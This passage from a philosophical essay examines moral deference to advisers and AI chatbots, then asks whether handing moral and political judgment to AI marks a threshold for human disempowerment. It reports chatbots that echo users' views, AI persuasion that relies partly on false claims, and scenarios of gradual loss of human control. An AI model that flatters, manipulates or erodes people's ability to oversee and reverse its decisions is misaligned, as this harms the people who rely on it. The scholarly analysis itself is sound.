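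People also ask for moral advice because someone else is better at noticing a particular kind of wrong. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice. A student from a minority group may recognise that a remark is racist when her white classmates would not, even though they agree with her that racism is wrong.

Hills would call some of these cases advice rather than testimony, because a person who takes advice uses it to guide her own thinking. Sliwa answers that the couple want the friend's judgment so that they can stop thinking about the question.

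If moral testimony is harmless, something else must explain why the vegetarian's belief seems defective. Sliwa argues that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so one friend's word is not a reliable guide. Someone who owns a possible Monet is in the same position if experts disagree about whether it is authentic. Other examples seem bad for different reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. A woman who consults her mother on every hard decision so that she can blame her later is avoiding responsibility.

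Sliwa's defence therefore applies much better to the wedding than to the wood. Reasonable people disagree about whether 300 homes matter more than a wood, just as they disagree about meat. By Sliwa's own reasoning, the councillor shouldn't settle the question by asking a single adviser, however sensible that adviser usually is. Political questions are often controversial, so pure deference on them is rarely justified, even if moral testimony is no different from testimony about facts.

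*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) makes a bolder case for deferring. As Enoch summarises it in *Moral Deference*, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose the councillor would decide 14 of 20 hard cases correctly by herself, while an adviser would get 18 right. If she insists on her own judgment, she wrongs people in four more cases, and they could fairly complain that she put her moral independence before their interests.

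Hills's milder claim can be true even if this argument is sound. Howell notes that deference would still differ from ordinary trust if it were always second best, even if the risk of doing wrong nearly always outweighed the drawbacks of deferring. But Enoch's argument also requires the councillor to be able to identify the expert. She would have to know that the adviser gets 18 cases right, and nobody has a list of the correct answers to check this against.

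### Checking an adviser's record

Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can find out which weather app is reliable by looking out of the window. McGrath thinks there is no equally independent way to check moral advice. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, will sometimes give opposite advice, and a listener who wants to know which of them is right has to use the moral judgment she hoped to replace. Pierson and Gibert infer from this that a person with terrible moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share it, whereas a person with a terrible sense of direction can still tell who gets her to the station.

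Sliwa gives two replies to the objection that moral judgments lack an independent check. First, if this were a reason to distrust a friend's moral judgment, it would be an equally good reason to distrust one's own. Second, people trust one another's eyesight and arithmetic, although they can check these only by looking or calculating for themselves. A listener needs some reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question at hand, and she can often get one from the adviser's experience or from sensible answers to related questions.

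These replies show that moral testimony can give people knowledge. They help much less with choosing between advisers who disagree, because checking each other's work nearly always brings two arithmeticians to agreement but often fails to do so for two moral philosophers. McGrath suggests that a person who has repeatedly disagreed with a friend and later come round to the friend's view has some reason to expect to do so again. McGrath regards the difficulty as one of degree, and says that moral mistakes can also produce visible trouble, such as unrest in an unjust society. But both kinds of evidence take years to collect, and a company may replace a chatbot within months.

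In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira argue that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deference to an equal. When two people are looking out of the same window, for example, it would be strange for one to take the other's word about whether it is raining. If this explanation is right, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser has better moral judgment than the person deferring. But that person would still need to know this, and high ratings for a chatbot's moral advice can't establish that its judgment is better than hers.

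An adviser may also have its own interests or serve someone else's. In *Moral advice and joint agency*, Wiland lists this among the familiar problems with moral testimony, since people who offer it sometimes have an agenda that the listener can't easily detect. Factual advice has this problem too, but a builder who lies about the number of affordable homes risks being caught when someone counts them.

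### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Even a perfect record of moral judgment would not establish who should decide. McGrath distinguishes the authority physicists have because they know more about physics from the authority to make decisions. Hospital ethics consultants mostly have the first kind, since they recommend a course of action, whereas the boards that review medical research can stop a study.

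In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others how to govern doesn't give someone the right to rule. His reply to an expert who claims power is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund doesn't deny that some people have such knowledge, but he holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He thinks reasonable people could reject any particular expert's claim to rule. For example, they may suspect that a well-educated ruling class would share biases that nobody has yet identified. Residents could object to an AI planner on the same grounds, since they can't rule out that its training biased it in favour of builders.

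Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. One of his models is an arbitrator, who should decide based on the reasons that apply to the two sides. Both sides should then follow the ruling instead of reopening the argument. On this view, the builder and the residents' group could have good reason to treat an AI's ruling as binding, even if they hadn't thought of the reasons behind it.

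Raz's test can be met for some people and not for others. A government agency may have authority over most citizens on the safety of medicines but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the agency. An AI that wrote planning rules might have authority over only some of the residents its rules applied to.

Raz also makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, even if someone else would decide them more accurately. For example, a matchmaking system might predict happy marriages better than the people involved, but that would not justify letting it assign spouses.

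Raz's exception is harder to apply to the wood, because no resident decides its future alone. An outvoted resident has to live with the council's decision just as she would have to live with an AI's. To protect the council's right to decide, the exception would have to cover communities as well as individuals, so that a town could have good reason to choose its own future even if it sometimes chose badly. Many people surveyed by the Collective Intelligence Project seem to believe something like this, since they said humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

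Estlund would not let a better-performing AI rule people who reasonably object to it. Raz might, if the AI helped them act on their reasons and the matter was not one they should decide for themselves. But neither view depends on moral testimony being especially defective. Estlund's objection applies equally to factual expertise. A chemist who knows that the town's water contains lead can't order her neighbours to replace their pipes just because she is right.

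### Values inside factual tasks

If deferring on values has greater drawbacks than deferring on facts, it makes sense to give machines the factual tasks and keep the evaluative ones, provided the two can be separated. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, gives a reason to doubt that they can be neatly separated. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

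Suppose the council uses an AI to listen for endangered bats, and the AI can report only "bats" or "no bats". If it misses a colony, the builder destroys it, which the council counts as a cost of 9. If it raises a false alarm, the builder waits a few weeks for a survey, which counts as 1. When the probability of bats is p, the expected costs are:

reporting "no bats" = 9 × p

reporting "bats" = 1 × (1 − p)

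Reporting "bats" is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A site with a 30% chance of bats is therefore reported as having bats under the first weighting and as having none under the second, even though the recordings and the probability are the same.

Whoever sets the cut-off decides how much a colony of bats matters compared with a delay to new homes. If the company that sells the system chose 0.5, a councillor who relies on a "no bats" result has accepted the company's value judgment, probably without knowing it. Using AI to read medical scans requires a similar value judgment, since someone must decide how many healthy patients to worry to catch one more tumour.

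Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for the bat detector, because a council that reads "30%" can apply its own cut-off. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that a scientist who reports 30% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. He is right that reporting a probability still involves some value judgment, including about when to stop collecting recordings, but this is usually much smaller than a hidden choice between cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5.

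Whether bats live in the wood is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values, and Rudner's argument doesn't change that. It shows that a single task can require both factual and moral judgment, so a task isn't safe to hand over just because it is called "factual". The council should also ask which mistakes the system avoids at the expense of making others, and who made that choice.

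### Moral advice from an AI

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a machine that would largely avoid pure deference. A user would enter her moral principles, and the machine would gather the relevant facts and advise her which option best fits them. They model it on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent, but the machine would judge by the user's own values. If the councillor said that she puts endangered species before builders' profits, it might tell her that another site has no bats and that her principles favour building there. She would be relying on it for facts and logic, much as she relies on the planning officer.

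People's principles rarely settle hard cases. The councillor may care about both bats and affordable homes without having decided how many homes would justify losing a colony. If the machine asks her, she has to make the moral judgment herself. If it chooses a figure for her, it supplies a value judgment and presents it as hers, as the maker of the bat detector did for the council. The machine also can't correct bad principles, so if she thinks renters don't matter, it will help her neglect them more consistently.

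Today's chatbots don't work from a stated list of the user's principles, and they can fail her in the situation where Sliwa thinks moral advice is most useful. Tom and Sara asked a friend because she had no stake in the answer. A chatbot has no stake either, but if it tends to agree with its users, as GPT-5.5 did in the donation experiment, it may just repeat the couple's own bias. Enoch's argument also fails if the chatbot agrees with its user, because repeating the councillor's opinion can't reduce her risk of doing wrong.

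Writers on AI have begun to ask whether a chatbot's moral statements count as testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, calls AI systems "pseudoexperts" because people must choose which ones to rely on, as they do with human experts, but the usual concepts of expertise and testimony were made for humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral problems don't show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally produce them.

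Advice can be reliable even if its source lacks understanding. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, and people rightly trust it. But a common reason for trusting a person applies less well to a model. Someone who has judged ten quarrels well has probably grasped something about fairness, so her friends can expect her to judge the eleventh well too. Ten good answers from a model may show only that its training included similar questions. In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May says that models have already been exposed to the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Before anyone speaks of AI "moral expertise", he wants new questions designed so that models can't do well just by predicting what people want to hear.

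A model's explanations may not solve this problem. Sliwa recommends asking an adviser "What makes you think so?" to find out whether she has thought the question through. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models justified low-stage choices in high-stage language, so a good explanation from such a model is poor evidence of how it will choose next time.

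This is a more serious problem for someone who defers than for someone who wants to understand. If a chatbot gives the councillor a good reason to keep the wood, the reason is just as good even if it played no part in the verdict. She can examine it, compare it with what residents have told her, and use it again when the playing field comes up. If she accepts the verdict on trust, she depends on the hidden process that produced it.

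In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour AI advisers that people can learn from. They consider the risk of moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral questions to a machine lose the ability to answer them. They also argue that people become more motivated to act morally when someone inspires them than when someone merely tells them what to do. A chatbot might improve the councillor's judgment without giving a verdict, by helping her imagine losing the wood, or growing up in a damp flat because nobody built the homes. It could also manipulate her, since a vivid story about either side can distort her view of the whole question.

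### The difference that survives

Adults can sometimes reasonably take moral beliefs on trust. Tom and Sara did so sensibly, and relying on others gives people with poor judgment the help they most need. Moral testimony can also provide knowledge, unless there is no moral knowledge to pass on.

A weaker asymmetry between moral and factual deference is much more plausible. Someone who defers on a moral question gives up, or at least doesn't gain, an understanding that matters more to acting well than a patient's understanding of her dose matters to getting better. She also usually has weaker evidence that her adviser is reliable, especially when reasonable people disagree. Deferring can still be worthwhile despite either drawback, and how serious each one is depends on the question. Both are minor when someone asks a chatbot whether her joke was unkind.

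The councillor also has to be careful because she decides on behalf of other people. If an AI calculated the number of affordable homes for her, she can show residents the calculation so they can check it for mistakes. But if she relied on it for the judgment that homes matter more than the wood, and can't explain why, she can offer the people who lose only the chatbot's word. Enoch would reply that her own mistakes also hurt those people, so refusing better advice wouldn't help them. That would be a strong argument if she could show them that the advice was better.

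## Whether delegating moral and political judgment marks a threshold for disempowerment

If a town lets an AI count the bats in its wood and the count turns out to be wrong, the residents can go back to counting bats because they still know why they wanted a count. If the town lets the AI decide whether bats matter, it is less clear what would make the residents take that decision back. This contrast is the basis for the claim that delegating evaluative judgment marks a threshold beyond which disempowerment becomes much more likely.

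### The argument in four steps

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that people are willingly giving up the power to decide by their own judgment, including their moral convictions. It says they do this because they confuse judgment with "reckoning", which means deciding by adding up data. *The decision no one authored* argues more specifically that people should keep exercising judgment over the ends a system serves and the standards its outputs must meet, whether or not the system is right.

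The following argument is a reconstruction that makes the worry precise enough to test.

1. People who delegate a factual task keep the standards by which they judge the result.
2. People who delegate an evaluative judgment hand over those standards.
3. Without the standards, they cannot tell when to take the task back.
4. So delegating evaluative judgment removes a safeguard that delegating factual tasks leaves in place.

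Suppose the council relies on an AI to forecast rents, and rents rise after the AI predicted a fall. The councillors wanted lower rents, so they can tell that the forecast was wrong and the result was bad. Now suppose they also let the AI decide how much rents matter compared with trees, and over ten years it recommends clearing five woods. Councillors who have adopted the AI's standards will think all five clearings were justified.

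Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that people have lost a safeguard against disempowerment. Disempowerment may never happen, and if it begins, someone may still notice.

### Losing influence with every moral judgment intact

People could also lose control of their society without delegating any moral judgment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because an employer who needs workers has to pay them and a government that needs soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

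People influence the economy through their work and spending. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can spend because they earn wages, which depend on someone needing their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge on principle would risk losing business to firms that did not.

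Culture has depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such a belief alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a fairly harmless early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing ended up in training data, and even another company's model could adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting.

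States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI also did the policing, the government would have little to fear from protests. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

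Trying to fix one of these systems can weaken another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying coffee, but the state would have economic power over citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

People can be disempowered without delegating evaluative judgment, because none of these mechanisms requires anyone to ask a machine what is right. A country's citizens might debate every moral question among themselves and never consult a chatbot about values. But if nobody needs their work and automated police can break up their protests, even excellent views about the wood may have no effect on what happens to it.

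A defender of the threshold argument can accept this, because the argument concerns one safeguard among several. The safeguards also depend on each other. Workers who could stop an unjust policy by striking won't strike if they let an AI decide what is unjust and it approves of the policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest a further connection. Before AI systems replace people, people working without AI will have to compete with people who use it. If the workers using AI are faster, they could win even if their work departs from human values, and important work would drift away from those values while humans were still employed to do it.

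Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. This is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that their account leaves little room for conflict.

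Jedlička's criticism makes moral judgment more important than it was in the original account. If stopping the slide into disempowerment depends on opposition, people must first think that something is wrong. Jedlička stresses that people's reactions to AI will depend on how they interpret what is happening to them. A public that took its interpretations from AI systems might never begin the resistance he expects.

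### Whether people really hand over their standards

The second premise is too strong. People have left moral judgments to clergy, courts and friends for thousands of years without losing every standard of their own. A woman who asks her priest whether she may leave her husband will probably follow his answer. But if he told her to steal from her sister, she would conclude that something was wrong with him. She still has her own general convictions and can check his verdicts against them.

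Delegation can also be partial. The council might let an AI settle disputes about fences but keep the decision about the wood for itself. The premise is plausible only when someone delegates so widely that she has nothing left to check the adviser with, like the rare Claude users who trusted nobody else's ethical guidance. Among conversations that already carried a risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority over them. That fits the worry, although people in distress may be more likely both to submit to a chatbot and to come to harm.

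Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's judgments are authentic, which requires that they fit her own values, and don't treat deference as harmful in itself. By values they mean lasting principles that guide her in many situations, which they think each person has to discover for herself. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains her illness to her could easily disempower her, but he does so only if his decisions depart from what she considers her own interest. By this criterion, a councillor who defers to an AI that shares her values is not yet disempowered.

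The criterion is important but difficult to apply. Suppose a resident comes to care more about homes after months of conversations with a chatbot. She may have discovered what she valued all along or absorbed the chatbot's view, and she would probably describe both in the same words. She also cannot compare her values with an original set that nobody influenced because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, culture shapes what people want and believe.

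Some evidence counts against the third premise. Some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted thought they should have listened to their own intuition, so they had handed over the decision but kept a standard for judging it. However, these users had delegated an action, and the main sample contained no clear case of a user who regretted a value judgment. The premise predicts this absence, because people who have given up their standards have no basis for regret, but such cases would also be absent if nobody's values had been distorted.

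Other people's standards are a further check. Even if the councillor has adopted the AI's view of woods, her neighbours may not have, and they can vote her out. The third premise is true of a whole town only if most of the people who might object have also delegated their judgment to systems that make the same mistakes.

### How an AI differs from a priest

This last condition is easier to meet with AI than with human advisers, because many people consult a few similar models. Suppose 1,000 towns each face a decision like the one about the wood, and any adviser has a 10% chance of a serious moral blind spot about it. If each town asks a different priest, and the priests' blind spots are unrelated, then about 100 towns go wrong and 900 are in a position to object. If all 1,000 ask the same AI, there is a 90% chance that none goes wrong and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number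 of bad decisions is

1,000 × 0.10 = 100

in both cases. But with the single AI, whenever one town goes wrong, no other town is left to notice.

The comparison makes priests seem more independent of one another than they are. Priests of one church share a scripture and a training, so they often make the same mistakes, and whole societies accepted slavery before AI existed. AI models are not identical either. The three that the Kleros team tested disagreed about some customer disputes, though all of them leaned heavily towards the company. The danger is a matter of degree, and it grows as people have fewer advisers to choose from.

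Another difference concerns skill. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green expects people who delegate decisions to AI to lose moral skill through lack of practice, an idea he credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. If he is right, people could keep the right to take a task back but lose the ability to do it. A council might dismiss its AI planner after 20 years and find that none of its members had ever settled a hard planning question. Santa Clara University's *How AI threatens human freedom* points out that when people delegate a job to another person, some human still knows how to do it and can explain it. A priest, for example, keeps practising moral judgment even if the believer who defers to him may lose some of her own skill.

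Sharma and colleagues would add that losing a skill does not always mean losing power. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still use GPS, and she can tell that it works because she arrives at the right harbour. Someone who has lost her moral judgment has no such test of its replacement. It is also far from certain that AI will erode moral judgment. As the title of Vallor's 2015 paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, suggests, technology may also strengthen moral skills. A chatbot that made the councillor defend her view of the wood could give her more practice than many council meetings do.

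Opacity is a further problem. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. The term doesn't refer to computers seizing power. In one version of the paper's tax office example, an algorithm picks people to audit when an official asks. In another, it constantly searches the records and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. In the most extreme version, nobody reviews what it does.

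Keeping an official in the process helps only if she can understand the basis for the algorithm's decision well enough to disagree with it. Danaher worries that some systems rely on factors too complex for anyone to follow. People may adopt these systems anyway for their better results, just as they might be tempted to hand power to an educated elite. He doubts that society can resist such systems, or adapt to them, without risking other things it values.

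*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes the same problem in a loan office. An officer tells a rejected applicant, "There is nothing I can do," because the officer's role is now a formality that makes a program's decision official. The applicant has nobody to appeal to. The eighteenth-century lawyer Edward Thurlow similarly complained that corporations had no body to punish and no soul to condemn. Legal systems have since found ways to restrict and punish corporations, which is some reason to think they could learn to do the same with AI.

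Opacity makes delegation harder to reverse, as the threshold argument requires, but it also weakens the argument's first premise. Predicting who has evaded tax, for example, is a factual task. A tax official who delegates it may still believe that the state should leave innocent people alone, but she can't apply that standard if the algorithm is her only way of finding out who is innocent. Standards are a safeguard only when people can check whether results meet them. Even a factual forecast may have someone else's value judgment built into its cut-offs.

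### Changing people's standards by argument

People can also lose their standards without delegating anything, if someone persuades them to adopt different ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well AI persuades people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

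The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and earned bonuses for success. They shifted participants 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI shifted participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

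The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at recognizing false information from a persuader.

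These participants heard a case and changed their minds, so they were not deferring. But factual claims, some of them false, accounted for much of the change in their political judgments. This is a problem for the threshold argument, which treats relying on AI for facts as safer. A resident who gets all her information about the wood from one persuasive chatbot may make every moral decision herself and still reach the conclusion the chatbot was steering her toward.

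The AI also affected what people did with small amounts of money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and an AI instructed to persuade raised it by about 21p. In the £97 donation experiment, an AI that only advised people made no significant difference. An AI's instructions may matter a great deal, but it is also much easier to give away part of £1 than part of £97.

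When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a separate follow-up after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on new donations. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to substantially change anyone's values, but many conversations might, and a study of isolated ones can't rule that out. Equal access to AI also would not prevent influence from passing to the companies that build the models, which Hackenburg and colleagues warn could happen because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

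### Four markers and three hard cases

If delegating moral and political judgment is not itself the threshold for disempowerment, three other markers could replace or supplement it. Revocability is whether people can realistically take a decision back. Authenticity is whether their judgments fit their own values. Leverage, the influence Kulveit and colleagues describe, is whether those who hold power still need these people. The markers lead to different conclusions in three hard cases.

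| Marker of the threshold | A believer follows her priest on moral questions | A town votes every year to renew an AI arbiter | A state delegates only forecasts but cannot function without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have delegated evaluative judgment | Yes | Yes | No |
| They cannot realistically reverse it | No | No, at least on paper | Yes |
| Their judgments are no longer their own | Only if she does not share his values | Depends on how residents judge the arbiter | No |
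| Those with power no longer need them | No | No | Not the citizens, but the state may lose leverage over its supplier |

Delegating moral and political judgment is too broad a marker of disempowerment, because it would put a religious believer who defers to her priest past the threshold, along with a large share of everyone who has ever lived. She can leave the church, although she might lose friends and family, and the church depends on her attendance and donations. If she chose the faith because she shares its values, her obedience expresses those values. Replacing the priest with a chatbot changes less than one might expect, at least at first, because the company that runs it wants her subscription.

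Delegating moral and political judgment is too narrow a marker of disempowerment, because it misses a state that delegates only its forecasts. Suppose ministers decide every question of value themselves, but have closed the national statistics office and rely on an AI's predictions to plan flood defences, pensions and hospital budgets. If a flood forecast is wrong, they will find out when the river floods, but they will still need the next forecast from the same supplier. That supplier could influence policy by skewing its forecasts.

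Revocability handles this case better and fits the most serious meaning of disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. An AI taking over a task from people doesn't meet that standard by itself, and neither does dependence. Modern states can't function without electricity, but they can regulate the companies that supply it and often replace them.

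The town is the hardest case for revocability. Its residents can dismiss the arbiter each year but always renew it. They may be satisfied with its rulings. They may also have no alternative because the local arbitrators have retired, or they may ask a chatbot how to vote. *The decision no one authored* describes people who remain fully able to intervene but author none of the decisions they accept. A right to reverse the AI's decisions protects the town only if someone can recognise a bad ruling, which takes standards that the residents may no longer have. The threshold argument is strongest in this case because delegation can remove people's reasons for using their formal powers while leaving all those powers in place.

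Authenticity would distinguish the satisfied town from the captured one, if anyone could observe it reliably. But testing for it would not detect the disempowerment of citizens who debate every moral question and have no power over the outcome. Measuring leverage would detect that, but it would miss people whom everyone needs but who may never use their power because they have stopped judging how it should be used.

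A separate difficulty is that the value of some political decisions depends on who makes them. RadicalxChange's *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* gives the example of a president who should hold office because the voters chose her. An AI that installed the same candidate after correctly predicting the vote would not give her the same claim to office. This is a good reason for voters to keep the decision, but it concerns legitimacy and would apply even if they could take back the power to decide at any moment.

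To take a task back from AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, have another way of doing the task, and have enough power to insist. Broad delegation of evaluative judgment makes problems harder to notice in a way that narrow factual delegation usually does not, which supports a weaker version of the argument. This doesn't establish a threshold, because people who can still act can recover their standards from neighbours who disagree, from bad results or from their own regret. A more plausible threshold is the point at which people have left the evaluation to AI and can neither manage without it nor make anyone listen. Nobody knows where that point lies. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence among open research questions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 with no calibrated cut-off.

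### Signs of a threshold being crossed

Researchers could look for such a threshold before anyone reached it. The most direct sign would be people following an AI against their own view even though its reasons have not persuaded them. To test for this, a researcher could first record participants' views, then have the AI disagree, vary the quality of its reasons, and give participants something to lose by complying. The finding that few people adopted badly justified moral advice suggests that such deference is not yet common, at least in experiments.

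For an institution, the equivalent sign is failure to reverse bad rulings. Before a trial of an AI arbiter, residents could agree on outcomes they would find unacceptable. Each year, the organisers could then add a few such rulings, unannounced, to a set of simulated cases. If residents overturned most of them in the first year and hardly any in the fifth, they would have lost either the ability to recognise bad rulings or the will to overturn them. Data from real offices would also help, such as how often loan officers overrule the program and whether appeals ever reach someone with the power to do so.

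A town council could test its dependence on AI by switching it off for a month. Slower decisions would be unsurprising. It would be more worrying if councillors could not explain what they were trying to achieve, or if no one in the town could do the work even slowly.

Model updates offer a natural experiment on whose standards people are using. When a company replaces a model, the model's verdicts on the same cases can change overnight. If users' opinions about fairness then moved in the same direction within a few months, while non-users' opinions did not, the users would probably be taking their standards from the company. Persuasion could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to check whether users could give reasons for their new opinions.

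Loss of leverage has to be measured in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of laws, and how much democratic processes still influence outcomes. A change in any one of these can have an innocent explanation. Laws, for example, were growing more complex long before AI could write them. The changes would be more alarming if they happened together while people overturned fewer bad rulings.

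The worry about disempowerment would be weaker if a town dismissed its AI arbiter after a bad ruling and settled its own disputes for a year. That would be better evidence that residents were still in control than their repeatedly voting by wide margins to keep the arbiter.
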